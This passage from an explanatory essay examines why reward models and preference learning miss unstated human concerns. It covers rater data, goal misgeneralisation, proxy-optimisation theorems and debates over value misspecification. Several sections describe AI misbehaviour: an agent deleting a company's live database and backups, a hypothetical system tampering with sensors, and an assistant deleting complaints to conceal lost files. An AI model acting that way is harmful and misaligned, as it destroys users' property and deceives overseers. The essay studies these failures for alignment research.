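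The expected information about the weight from one of these comparisons is p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the intact answer wins. This is 0.25 when either answer is equally likely to win, and about 0.000045 when the intact answer wins 99.995% of the time. Estimating the weight with a standard error of 1 point would take about four even comparisons, or about 22,000 of the lopsided ones. For a comparison to be even, the broken answer would have to be 10 points better in quality. Ordinary data collection is unlikely to produce such a pair, and anyone designing one would already need a rough idea of the weight.

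The size of the weight matters because it determines how much other qualities must improve to outweigh the condition. In the earlier example, a learned weight of 3 would give A a score of 6, and the system would correctly choose it over B. But if B's quality rose to 7, the system would choose B, even though A would still be better by 13 to 7.

When the intact answer wins every time, the best-fitting weight is infinite, because a larger weight always makes the wins more probable. A penalty on large weights keeps it finite, so its size depends largely on how strong a penalty the developer chose. Raters' careless mistakes lower it further. If they mark the wrong answer 1% of the time, the intact answer wins about 99% of comparisons, which the formula converts to a weight of about 4.6. A system with that weight would break the condition whenever doing so made the answer 5 points better in other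 ways.

### What the general error bound leaves open

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove a more general result for scores that are weighted sums of d known features. Write v for the error, meaning the learned list of weights minus the true list. For each comparison, let x be the list of differences between the two answers' features. Averaging x xᵀ over all n comparisons gives a matrix, Σ. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

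√(vᵀ(Σ + λI)v) ≤ C × √((d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n) + λB²)

Here C is a fixed constant, I is the identity matrix, and B is the limit the analyst assumes in advance on the length of the list of weights. The analyst also chooses λ, a small positive number. If L is the greatest length of any answer's list of features, γ is 1 / (2 + e^(−LB) + e^(LB)), which is the value of p(1 − p) when the scores differ by LB. When LB is 10, γ is again about 0.000045. Because γ² is in the denominator, the guarantee is much weaker when scores can differ by a lot.

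When λ is 0, the left-hand side depends only on vᵀΣv, the average squared error in the score differences that the model predicts for the training pairs. The bound guarantees that these predictions become accurate as n grows. But if a feature never differs within a pair, its entry in every x is 0, so an error of any size in its weight has no effect on the left-hand side, and the bound doesn't limit that error.

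A positive λ adds a limit, but not a useful one. As n grows, the tightest bound on that weight's error is C × B, a multiple of the limit the analyst assumed before seeing any data.

The data can also fail to cover combinations of features. If the responses being compared always differ in courtesy by the same amount as they differ in accuracy, the data determine the sum of the two weights but not each weight, because the two features never vary separately.

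Not knowing a feature's weight does no harm as long as future options all have that feature to the same degree. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, two actions have features (1, 1) and (1, 0), so comparing them reveals nothing about the first feature's weight, but choosing between them doesn't require it. They also construct a problem with four actions in which a system that picks the highest learned score falls short by at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons it has. A system that lowers the scores of poorly covered options keeps improving with more data.

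Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023) note in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* that existing methods can guarantee the best behaviour only if their data evenly covers all prompts and answers. They call this condition "extremely hard to satisfy in practice", because the number of possible answers is exponentially large.

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, measure coverage by the ratio of how often a trained model gives an answer to how often its starting model did. If an answer goes from one in a million to every time, the ratio is a million. They prove that methods which train the language model directly on a fixed set of comparisons need this ratio to stay within a limit for every model that training could produce. Methods that use a separate reward model and penalise drift from the starting model need this only for models close to the starting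 one, which is much easier to achieve. But the penalty has to allow some drift for the model to improve, and that drift may be enough to make a rare, harmful answer common.

### How prompts, answers, raters and forms filter concerns

Movva and colleagues divide the making of a preference dataset into three steps. Someone supplies a prompt, a model usually writes the answers, and a rater marks the better one. A concern can go unrecorded at any of these steps.

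People mostly write prompts to request something, so they rarely write about things that are already fine. Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues (2025), in *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment*, compare learning from observed behaviour to a survey that samples the wrong population. A larger sample reduces only the random part of a survey's error, so thousands more prompts from offices that have backups would still rarely mention backups.

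How a developer generates the answers matters just as much. Movva and colleagues compare two datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, whose creators gave participants the same instruction to start conversations about values. PRISM's answers came from 21 language models and differed mainly in style, tone and whether the model would discuss a topic such as abortion. For Community Alignment, one model wrote four answers at a time, with instructions to express diverse values. Those answers differed more in content, for example in whether they brought up environmental issues or recommended luxury or budget options. PRISM's raters therefore had fewer chances to express a view on such content.

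Differences in what answers mention can also mislead. In Community Alignment, answers that emphasised sustainable options won 34 percentage points less often, after allowing for length. The raters may have wanted a travel tip without the environmental advice. Their choices don't show that they would accept a ruined coastline, because the coast was in the same state whichever answer they picked. A reward model that used mentions of the environment as a proxy for its condition could learn a weight with the wrong sign. This resembles Grice's point that people find it odd to hear about a concern that is already satisfied.

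Raters can only mark down problems they notice. Two scripts for freeing up disk space may look equally good, even though one deletes files permanently. If raters never spot the difference, each script wins half the time. This is worse than having no data, because the feature varies between the scripts and the comparisons are evidence that its weight is 0. Measures of coverage would show no problem. If raters notice the permanent deletion half the time, the safe script wins about 75% of comparisons, and the formula gives a weight of 1.1 instead of the true 10. With that weight, the system in the earlier example would still choose B.

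Raters' choices also depend on their role. On LMArena, a public site where people vote between two models' answers to their own prompts, refusing lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. Movva and colleagues found that these votes often favoured toxic content. In HH-RLHF, a dataset Anthropic collected to train helpful and harmless assistants, answers that went along with violent or illegal requests won 14 points less often. People voting on answers to their own requests mostly judge whether they got what they asked for, and anyone the answer might hurt has no vote. When Movva and colleagues corrected the labels on the harmful LMArena examples, safety on a standard test of reward models improved by 37%, with no loss in overall performance. The correction worked because the harm was visible in the text and the researchers knew to look for it.

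*Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences* reports that 5 to 10 concepts, such as whether an answer uses headings or gets straight to the point, explain much of the preference signal in each of six widely used datasets of raters' choices. A concern that affects one comparison in ten thousand would add almost nothing to a measure like this, however strongly people felt about it.

The form reduces a rater's judgement to a single choice. Someone who finds both answers unacceptable still has to choose one. The Bradley–Terry formula couldn't use a verdict of "neither" because it depends only on the difference between the two scores, which stays the same if both are lowered equally. Rodemann and colleagues add that, as with other questionnaires, some people skip sensitive questions and others tend to pick whichever option comes first or last.

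Written comments recover part of what is missing from raters' choices. Some Community Alignment raters explained their choices in writing, and Movva and colleagues compared these explanations with features that their method had found without using the explanations. About 60% of the explanations matched at least one of the four features that most distinguished the two answers, compared with 33% for four features picked at random from the rest. So raters can often say something relevant about why they chose an answer. But raters who are asked why one answer is better talk about how the answers differ, and a condition that both answers share is as likely to be missing from the comment as from the choice.

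Rodemann and colleagues would rather have developers write down principles in advance than infer them from behaviour. A written principle can protect something that never varies in the data, if someone thinks to write it down.

### Can fresh answers fill the gaps?

So far, we have mostly assumed that developers collect their comparisons once. They can also train the model for a while, have it write new pairs of answers, collect new labels and repeat. Researchers call such data on-policy because the answers come from the model's current policy, which is how it chooses what to write.

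This could quickly correct the mistake in the two-option example. A system with no weight on the condition starts offering B, so raters see B next to A and choose A almost every time. Because B is 2 points better in quality, a few of these choices are enough to show that the condition is worth more than 2. Nobody has to think of the problem beforehand, because raters see it once the system makes the mistake. This is the best reason to think that feedback training can find tacit concerns by itself.

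*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) proves that collecting new comparisons in each round of training can be much more efficient than using a fixed dataset. With large enough batches, each round makes the model's answers cover the ideal model's answers better, so the next batch is more informative. Here C measures how badly the starting model covers the ideal one, R is the limit on the size of the weights, and ε is the error the developer will accept. Under the paper's assumptions, a fixed dataset needs about C/ε² comparisons in the worst case, while fresh data need about the larger of C × ln(R/ε) and R²/ε². If C is 1,000, R is 5 and ε is 0.1, a fixed dataset needs about 100,000 comparisons and fresh data about 3,900, ignoring constants. Fresh data also did better in the paper's experiments.

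However, the proof assumes that the ideal model's answers vary by at least λ in every feature (a different λ from the one in the earlier bound). The error allowed after each round contains a factor of 1/λ, so the guarantee becomes useless as λ approaches 0. λ is likely to be tiny for a background condition, because a model that behaves well almost never breaks it.

The odds that the ideal model gives an answer that breaks the condition depend partly on the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. Kim and colleagues say this penalty is typically set between 0.01 and 0.1. At 0.1, a 10-point concern divides those odds by e^100, a number with 44 digits. Pairs of answers from such a model would practically never differ in whether they broke the condition.

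Fresh pairs may also stop including both A and B before raters have corrected a mistake. At the same setting, a learned lead of 2 points for B multiplies its odds against A by e^20, or about 485 million. After one strong round of training, nearly every pair could contain two B answers, and the weight would cancel again. Developers can reduce this risk by comparing new answers with older ones.

New answers also need new judgements. In the standard procedure that Song and colleagues describe, the model writes new answers throughout training, but they are scored by a reward model fitted to a fixed set of human comparisons. If that reward model favours the wrong answer, generating more answers only repeats the error. Developers often use another AI system to label new pairs, since people are slow and expensive. Kim and colleagues assume that the labels match the true preferences, and note that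 otherwise the model learns the preferences of whoever or whatever supplies the labels. If the labelling system overlooks a concern, the model trained on its labels will overlook it too.

Deliberately varying the answers that raters compare removes some of these limits. Zhu and colleagues suggest looking for pairs of answers that differ in the ways past comparisons cover worst. Kim and colleagues propose taking half the answers from the current model and half from a design chosen in advance to keep the largest uncertainty about any answer small. This design removes the need for the assumption about λ, and two rounds are enough. But both methods work from a list of features and a set of possible answers. They can show B to a rater if B is in the set and the list includes the condition that B breaks, but they can't vary something that stays the same across every available answer.

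Many tacit concerns are about things that stay the same whichever answer the rater prefers. In an office with nightly backups, different answers may delete different files, but the files would be lost only in an office without backups. Similarly, other people will go on existing whichever of two recipes a cook receives. Some effects do depend on the answer but appear only after the rater has submitted the form, as when a tidy-looking spreadsheet hides a payment due next year.

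A model cannot offer raters an option that no system can yet carry out, so their feedback does not record concerns about it. Developers could describe such an option in advance and ask raters what they think of it, but someone would have to think of the option first.

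## Why does an omission stay hidden until circumstances change?

Developers usually test a model before release on held-out data, examples that they collected along with the training data and then set aside. Good results show that the model has learned more than its training examples. But the held-out examples come from the same source, so a feature that never varied in training doesn't vary in the test either. If every office in the training data made nightly backups, so did every office in the held-out data, and the test won't lower the score of a reward model that gives the files no weight.

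Tests also tend to miss a condition that rarely changes. Suppose one comparison in 10,000 would reveal the omission and the developer holds out 1,000 comparisons for testing. There is about a 90% chance that none of them would reveal it. If one does, the model's accuracy drops by a tenth of a percentage point, and few developers would investigate a drop that small.

### A coin that was always in the same place

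The best-known demonstration of this problem uses the video game CoinRun, in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. For *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The agent earned 10 points for the coin and nothing for anything else. When they then put the coin in random places, the agent generally ignored it and carried on to the end of the level, still avoiding the obstacles competently.

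This is an example of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in new surroundings but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. An ordinary held-out test would not have caught it. The game generates its levels automatically, so the agent could have shown that it coped with layouts it had never seen, but the coin would have been in the same place in all of them.

In another of their experiments, an agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of the cases they counted. The rewards had given it no reason to prefer colour to shape, so the preference came from some other part of how it learned. The same is true of the weights in a reward model that its training data leave undetermined.

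In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. This worked because the reward was already correct. Once the coin and the end of the level were in different places, an agent that ran past the coin earned nothing, and training could correct it. Tacit concerns are harder to recover this way. If the people giving feedback don't notice that a concern is at stake, the reward omits it too, and more varied training situations won't help until somebody rewards the right behaviour in them.

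### How rare the revealing cases can be

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) study training in which even fewer levels reveal the wrong goal. They first prove that a small share of revealing levels may not be enough to stop an agent from learning that goal. A level is revealing if an agent can pursue the wrong goal perfectly there and still do badly by the standard of the right one. If scores run from 0 to 1 and 1% of training levels are revealing, an agent that always pursues the wrong goal perfectly loses at most 1 point on each revealing level and nothing on the others, so its average is within 0.01 of the best possible.

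Training never reaches the best possible score exactly. If the developer accepts any agent within 0.01 of it, this one passes. If every level in deployment is revealing and the wrong goal can lower the score on each by more than 0.8, the agent can fall more than 0.8 short of the best score there, even though its training results looked nearly perfect. The proof shows that such an agent can exist and pass, not that training will produce one.

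In one maze game, a mouse had to find cheese that was usually in the top left corner. With ordinary training, which draws levels at random from a fixed mix, the mouse learned to head for the corner unless about 10% of the levels had the cheese elsewhere. In a version where the cheese usually sat on a dish, the mouse learned to seek the cheese when only about 1% of the levels had it away from the dish. Another game, CoinRun, needed no more than 2% of such exceptions. Because the share needed varies by task, a developer can't rely on one figure for all of them.

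Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tested a way to make rare cases count for more. A second program searches for levels where the agent has high regret, which is the gap between its score and the best possible score on that level, and the agent trains on those. A mouse that ignores the cheese has high regret whenever the cheese is away from the corner, so these levels become more common in training without anyone identifying the mistake. An ideal version of this method provably prevents the failure on every mix of the available levels.

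The method worked well in practice when the program had the exact best score for each level. The most flexible version then handled every share of revealing levels the researchers tried, down to one in 100,000. The method was less reliable when the program had to estimate the best score from past attempts. In a maze where the agent collects keys to open chests, it then did worse than ordinary training.

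This is encouraging for rare cases, but the method assumes that the agent can train on revealing levels and that the reward is reliable there. An omitted concern breaks the second assumption. Regret depends on the reward, so if the reward doesn't count lost files, deleting all of them doesn't increase an assistant's regret. The lost files therefore wouldn't lead a search for high regret to select the offices without backups.

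### Four ways that circumstances change

The examples so far involve an unchanged system in a new setting. The coin moves, or a firm without backups installs the assistant. Developers can test the system in such a setting if they can think of it and build or simulate it.

Making a system more capable can expose an omission even in a familiar setting, because the system has more options. Suppose the office assistant's developer upgrades it so that it can also manage the backup service. The backups are now among the largest old files it can delete. Its goal and the office haven't changed, but before the upgrade it couldn't have deleted the backups.

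Greater skill can make the outcome worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers a system that plans by predicting the results of its actions and scoring those results. Better predictions usually help such a system behave more sensibly in new surroundings, but if the scoring is biased, they can also help it pursue the wrong goal more competently. Langosco and colleagues similarly contrast agents that competently pursue the wrong goal with incompetent agents, which can cause accidents but won't consistently pursue a bad result.

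Stronger optimisation can also expose an omission, even when the setting and the available options stay the same. Suppose one deletion plan in 100,000 destroys something irreplaceable, and such plans free more space than any others. An assistant that considers 10 random plans and picks the one that frees the most space has a 0.01% chance of choosing a destructive plan. If it considers a million, the chance is about 99.995%. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses this effect in *An Even Deeper Atheism* under the name "extremal Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. A slightly wrong goal may match the right one across the options a weak search reaches, but not across the larger range a strong search covers.

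Deploying a system can also change the world so that its training data no longer match it. Suppose a route planner is trained on data from a period when few drivers used it. Sending one car down a quiet street saves that driver a minute and bothers nobody. Once most drivers use the planner, it sends thousands of cars down the same street, and the residents lose the quiet they had never needed to ask for. In the office, staff may stop keeping their own copies of documents because the assistant always finds what they need, so the spare copies that made its deletions harmless gradually disappear.

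Changes of this last kind are the hardest to test for before release, because a small trial doesn't alter the world much. A developer can at least repeat old tests after an upgrade, or let the system search harder during a test than it will in use. But either test still needs a measure of what people would lose, which the proxy objective doesn't provide.

### What optimisation does to an omitted concern

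*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives a mathematical model of optimisation under an incomplete proxy. The state of the world is a list of attributes, and people's utility rises with each one. The attributes all use limited resources, so once the resources run out, raising one attribute means lowering another. Each attribute also has a minimum value. A robot receives a proxy that rises with some of the attributes and omits the rest, and it keeps changing the world to raise that proxy as far as resources allow.

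Their first theorem is that if this process settles at some final state, every omitted attribute is at its floor there. If an omitted attribute were above its floor, the robot could lower it a little and spend the freed resources on an attribute that the proxy counts. That would raise the proxy, so the state wouldn't be final. This happens even if the robot has no hostility to the omitted attribute.

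Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a service that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue (A), the quality of engagement (B), the diversity of content (C) and the well-being of the community (D). Utility is A + B + C + D. They represent users' limited attention by requiring A² + B² + C² + D² to be at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure and community well-being is extremely hard, so the proxy is just A + B.

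Suppose the service starts at (1, 1, 7, 7), with little revenue or engagement but plenty of diversity and well-being, and that every floor is 0. If the robot raises A and B equally, taking the resources equally from C and D, the service passes through these states.

| A, B, C, D | Proxy (A + B) | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 7, 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3, 3, 6.4, 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 10 | 20 |
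| 6, 6, 3.74, 3.74 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7, 7, 1, 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07, 7.07, 0, 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

At the start, a small gain in revenue reduces diversity by only about a seventh as much, so the trade is well worth making. At (5, 5, 5, 5), the loss equals the gain, and utility is at its maximum. By (7, 7, 1, 1), the loss is seven times the gain. The proxy rises throughout, so it doesn't indicate when to stop.

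Even surveying users might not reveal the problem in time. A developer who surveyed them when the proxy was at 6, 10 and 12 would find each time that they were better off than at launch. At 14, after 99% of the proxy's total rise, they would be exactly as well off as at launch. Their utility would then fall by nearly 2 points as the proxy rose by the last 0.14. Comparing each survey with the previous one would show the decline sooner, but the early results would still give the developer good reason to trust the proxy.

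### When the loss has no limit

The final loss in this example is modest because diversity and well-being can't fall below 0. The second theorem shows when the loss can be as large as you like. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that optimising any incomplete proxy will eventually push utility to any given level u or below, if the floor under an omitted attribute is low enough, exactly when a compactness condition holds. The condition is that, for every u, the states that the resources allow and that give people at least u form a compact set, which is one that has a limited extent in every direction and includes its own boundary. Roughly speaking, pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad.

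Because the set is compact, one of its states has the highest proxy score in the set. If the floor leaves room, the robot can beat that score by lowering an omitted attribute and using the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy. Any state with a higher score lies outside the set, where utility is below u, so a robot that raises the proxy as far as it can will end up there.

In a smaller example, people care about x and y, limited resources keep x + y at or below 0, and the proxy counts only x. If utility is x + y, the robot can trade y for x forever without harming anyone, because each point of x gained makes up for a point of y lost. The condition rules this case out because the feasible states with utility of at least 0 form an endless line, which isn't compact.

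Now suppose that utility is 10 − e^(−x) − e^(−y), so that people care more about each attribute as it becomes scarcer. The states that give people at least u now form a compact set. Utility is 2.5 at x = −2 and y = 2, rises to 8 when both are 0, and falls back to 2.5 at x = 2 and y = −2. It is about −45 at x = 4 and y = −4 and about −393 at x = 6 and y = −6, and it would keep falling unless y had a lower bound.

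Most tacit concerns seem closer to the second case. People hardly notice a small change in a room's oxygen, but they would give up almost anything to get it back if it ran out.

### Where the model may not apply

The model assumes that the proxy never depends on what it omits, but it often does. A service whose users are miserable may lose them and the advertising revenue they bring. Suppose that, for this reason, neither A nor B can exceed D. The proxy score is then highest at about (5.77, 5.77, 0, 5.77), where utility is 17.3, higher than at launch. Well-being survives because revenue depends on it, though diversity still falls to 0. This kind of protection is common, and it may explain why companies that care only about profit look after many things their customers never mention. It lasts only while the proxy depends on what it omits. A more capable system might find a way to keep unhappy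 users, and then well-being would no longer contribute to the proxy score.

The robot in the model also optimises without limit. Real systems stop earlier because they run out of time or their developers penalise them for drifting too far from their original behaviour. In the recommendation example, stopping at any proxy score up to 14 leaves people at least as well off as at the start. But the developer must choose when to stop without being able to measure utility, and a competitor whose system goes a little further will report a higher score. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose keeping the robot from changing what the proxy omits and letting people revise the proxy as the robot optimises.

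An omission may also stay hidden because the omitted concerns don't yet compete with the proxy for resources. If the service starts badly run, at (1, 1, 1, 1), it uses only 4 of its 100 units. The robot can raise A and B to 7 without touching diversity or well-being (C and D), and utility rises from 4 to 16. Up to this point, the robot is a complete success. It can then raise A and B further only by taking from diversity and well-being, so a wasteful starting point can hide the omission for longer. Some concerns may never compete with the proxy. A polite greeting takes almost no effort, so an assistant has little reason to drop it even if its goal gives politeness no weight.

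The assumption that more is always better is also doubtful for many background conditions. People want a room to be neither too hot nor too cold, and they don't want ever more company. The general reasoning still applies if keeping a condition within its proper range takes resources that could otherwise increase the proxy, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove their theorems only for attributes that people always want more of.

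### How costly is one missing concern?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, argued in 2009 that losing a single dimension of human value could leave the future worthless. His best-known example is boredom. A system that learned everything else people value might find the best possible experience and replay it forever. The wish to avoid this is clearly tacit, since nobody has ever needed to ask not to relive the same moment over and over. Carlsmith mentions two of Yudkowsky's other examples. If the system didn't value contact with reality, everyone might end up in experience machines, and a future shaped without concern for consciousness might be full of activity that nobody experiences.

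People disagree about whether all value would be lost in these cases. Carlsmith says some of his friends hold views that imply endless repetition, or life in an experience machine, would be fine. Many of De Brigard's participants chose to stay in the machine. Many other people would consider such a future a terrible loss.

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) objects that Yudkowsky's examples each reduce one component of value to zero, so they are weak evidence about smaller errors. (X-risk means existential risk, the danger of human extinction or something comparably bad.) A face without a nose looks badly wrong, but image generators trained on photographs almost never leave out the nose. A child drawing from memory might, just as a person trying to write down everything humans value might leave out something important. Grace suspects that systems trained on a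 lot of data would make smaller mistakes. She adds that people's values differ too, so a system whose values differed from yours by a similar amount might be no worse than other people deciding the future.

Suppose the proxy in the example with x and y does include y, but with only a fraction of its true weight. The robot then stops where its own score is highest.

| Weight on y, as a share of the true weight | Utility where the robot stops |
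|---|---|
| All of it | 8 |
| One half | 7.9 |
| One tenth | 6.5 |
| One hundredth | −0.1 |
| None | No limit to the fall |

In this example, halving the weight hardly matters, and even a tenth of it prevents most of the fall. With no weight, only the lower limit stops the fall. Grace is right that small errors can be harmless, and Yudkowsky can also be right to worry about missing components. The remaining question is whether training gives components the wrong weight or omits them entirely.

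Faces may be a misleading example of a hidden omission, because an image generator learns by imitation. Nearly every photograph of a face includes a nose, so the generator learns to draw one. If raters compared only faces with noses, their choices would provide no evidence that people want noses. Developers train language models with both imitation and comparisons. Imitating human writing may teach a model about a constant background condition, but optimising a score afterwards may reward the model for ignoring what it learned.

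Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, agree that some errors are harmless. If the learned score is never wrong by more than a small amount ε, choosing the option with the highest learned score loses at most 2ε. But they expect the score to be almost perfect in situations that people understand easily and completely wrong in some others. Their main example is a system that tampers with the sensors people use to check on it. Everything looks fine to the raters, so the score is high whatever is really happening.

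They also answer the argument about faces. A system can produce a typical face by copying existing examples, but there are no examples to copy for results better than any human has achieved. The obvious alternative is to search for whatever a learned judge scores highest, but when they wrote, the image that a face detector rated most face-like was not a face. They leave open whether another method would avoid this problem. They also note that a system could understand what people want and still not act on it, if its training had aimed it at something else.

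Carlsmith is sympathetic to Yudkowsky's argument but says it isn't airtight, because someone would still have to show when a slightly wrong goal diverges from the right one. He also notes that the argument isn't limited to machines. By the same reasoning, two people with slightly different ideas of happiness would each create a future that the other considers nearly worthless. If that seems too pessimistic about people, the argument may also overstate the danger from AI systems with small errors in their goals.

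Jenner and Treutlein's point also makes the second table less reassuring. Even a tenth of the proper weight prevented disaster there, but only because the robot's y was the y that people cared about. Suppose an office assistant gives some weight to lost files, but recognises a loss only when somebody complains. In training, people complained whenever they lost a file, so losses and complaints were indistinguishable. A more capable assistant with control of the mail server could lose files and still keep complaints at zero by deleting the complaints.

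## Do current AI systems know and respect what users leave unsaid?

A language model learns about people from an enormous body of text before feedback training begins, so it could know about many tacit concerns that raters' feedback never recorded. It might not act on that knowledge when it works for a user.

### What people bother to write down

How often people write about something can differ greatly from how often it happens. Gordon and Van Durme (2013) call this mismatch reporting bias in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*. They counted phrases in about a trillion words of web text from around 2006. "Murdered" appeared about 2.8 million times and "breathed" about 725,000 times. People wrote that someone "was late" fifteen times as often as that someone "was on time". They mentioned plane crashes more than twice as often as motorcycle crashes, although the United States had 83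 plane crashes in 2006 and more than 100,000 motorcycle crashes. Gordon and Van Durme attribute the bias partly to Grice's rule against telling people more than they need, and partly to writers' wish to be interesting.

A machine that assumed these counts described the world accurately would make strange mistakes. Cyc, a long-running project to give computers common sense, once concluded that everyone born before 1900 was famous, because the only people from earlier times in its database were famous. Some facts, such as that you can't grab something out of reach, hardly appear in text because children learn them before they can talk.

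Reporting bias does less harm to a model's knowledge of what people value than to its knowledge of how often things happen. People write more about murder than about breathing because murder disturbs them, so text can still be a decent guide to what they value. Gordon and Van Durme suggest that the more people value something, the more likely they are to report on it, even when the news is unsurprising. For example, reports of a forest fire give the number of homes destroyed but rarely the number of chipmunks killed.

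People also reveal what they normally expect when they write about exceptions. "I hadn't slept in days" implies that people usually sleep every day, and "The tree had no branches" implies that most trees have some. Exceptions reveal concerns in the same way. People rarely write that the air in their home is breathable, but an inquest into a carbon monoxide death shows that they want it to be. The second section drew on Brandeis's dissent about wiretapping, a novel about a world without children, and Nozick's experience machine. Each describes a real or imagined breach of a background condition. A large library used to train a model probably contains more such cases than most of the model's users have encountered.

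Text gives less information about how much one concern should count against another. A hundred novels that depict human extinction as a catastrophe show that people oppose it, but not how much convenience they would give up to make it slightly less likely. Text also can't describe a condition that nobody has broken or thought of breaking.

*Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?* (Shwartz and Choi, 2020) studied how well language models overcome gaps in their training text. It found that generalising helped the models judge the plausibility of common things that people seldom mention. But the models also tended to overestimate the plausibility of very rare things, which exaggerated the bias already in the text. Those models are now old, and the study was about facts rather than values. If something similar holds for concerns, a model might readily warn of a dramatic danger but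 be slower to raise a dull one, such as whether last night's backup ran.

### Knowing a value and acting on it

By 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 could answer everyday moral questions sensibly, and it usually did what people meant even when their wording was loose. *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (Matthew Barnett, 2023) argued that this should make some long-standing pessimists at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, more hopeful. Yudkowsky had written a story in which someone wishes for their mother to be further from the centre of a burning building, and a genie throws her out of it. The wisher hadn't said that she should survive unharmed. Nate Soares of MIRI made a similar point in 2017 using Disney's *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse tells an enchanted broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room.

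Barnett's claim is about getting human values out of an AI system in a usable form. He doesn't claim that MIRI expected advanced AI to be ignorant of those values. A system might understand what people want and still be no help, because it could lie or say nothing. Anyone could ask GPT-4 which of two outcomes was better and get an answer, and Barnett thought its judgments were approaching those of an average person. He expected later models to provide something close to a function that rates any outcome by human standards, and he quotes several MIRI writers who had said such a function would be hard to build. Timing was part of the surprise, as Rob Bensinger of MIRI has said that he and Yudkowsky didn't expect AI to handle language so well so early.

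The usual reply is that the hard part was always getting a system to care about human values. Barnett admits his version of this reply is a caricature, but he also quotes a passage from MIRI's technical agenda that makes the point well. People can understand that sex evolved for reproduction without turning against contraception. Similarly, a system could work out exactly what its designers intended and have no motive to bring it about. Barnett accepts that motivation is a further problem, and he doesn't claim that GPT-4 cares about maximising human value. He objects only to the suggestion that motivation was ever the whole problem.

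Bensinger had summarized the reply by saying that the genie knows but doesn't care. Barnett reads this as a warning about a system that pursues the goal it was given too exactly. Such a genie is obedient and may know that the mother's health matters to the person making the wish, but her health isn't part of its goal. Her health is therefore an omitted concern in the sense used here, which shows that a system can understand a concern and still omit it.

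Barnett seems to be right, on the evidence he quotes, that extracting human values has turned out easier than MIRI expected. This helps with many tacit concerns. For example, a developer who wants to know whether people would mind losing files with no backup can ask a language model instead of collecting comparisons, and the answer will almost certainly be yes.

Barnett sets the standard at roughly human judgement and argues that a stricter one would be unreasonable. That standard is fair for rescuing someone from a burning building, but it helps less with concerns that people have never examined. If the option is unprecedented, such as permanently removing a child's capacity for boredom, the average person has no settled view for a model to match.

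The developer also has to describe the outcome in enough detail. A model told only that an assistant will delete some large old files may approve, because the description doesn't mention that there are no other copies. Someone has to find that out and include it in the question. As Jenner and Treutlein warned, a judge that is reliable about ordinary outcomes may also be wrong about the unusual ones that a powerful search for high scores finds.

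We can test Barnett's prediction that systems in the near future would not fail dramatically at filling a cauldron or at similar tasks against later events. Systems that only answer questions have few chances to cause such a failure, but agents have more. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident that year at a company called PocketOS. An agent that was reportedly working on a task in the staging environment, a separate copy of a system used for trials, deleted the company's live database along with backups. This disrupted the car-rental businesses that depended on it. The instruction had not enforced the limit the user had in mind.

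This accident looks a lot like the broom example, and like the office assistant in the last section that could delete its own backups. We can infer little from one accident about how often agents fail, and we can't tell from the outcome alone what the agent knew. If asked whether a company wants to keep its live database, almost any current model would answer yes.

### What developers ask for

Developers have tried to close this gap with written instructions. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic distinguishes what a user asks for from the goal behind the request and from background standards the user might not think to mention. For example, someone who wants help with a program probably wants it to stay in the same programming language. Anthropic asks Claude to read requests neither too literally nor too liberally, and to take special care with destructive actions when it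 works with little supervision.

OpenAI's Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave, covers side effects, which are consequences of an agent's work that the user did not ask for and might not approve of. Under the spec, models should keep these effects small, especially when they are hard to undo, and tell the user about them.

Both companies have therefore written a general rule, which matters because no list of particular constraints could be complete. The model must still recognise when something is at stake. It can also overapply the rule, because an assistant that guesses at a user's deeper wishes and acts on them may go further beyond what was asked than one that takes the request literally.

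### Looking before acting

Sirdeshmukh and Wetter built 205 scenarios to test whether agents notice unstated requirements. Most are everyday iPhone tasks. In one, the user asks the agent to forward an email thread to a new vendor, and the thread contains internal comments about pricing. Another language model, Claude Opus 4.5, simulates the phone by following a written script. The agent sees the request and the apps and settings it can use, but it has to find the hidden requirement by exploring the phone. It passes a scenario only if it meets every criterion on a list.

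In another scenario, the user wants to share a colleague's AirPods to listen to a podcast, with one earbud each. An agent that only connected the AirPods could report success, but the two listeners would hear different things at different volumes, because the phone is set to stereo with the balance shifted heavily to the right. The agent also needs to combine the two channels, centre the balance and restart the podcast, which pauses when the channel setting changes. In one run shown in the paper, an agent checked the audio settings, saw both problems and fixed them.

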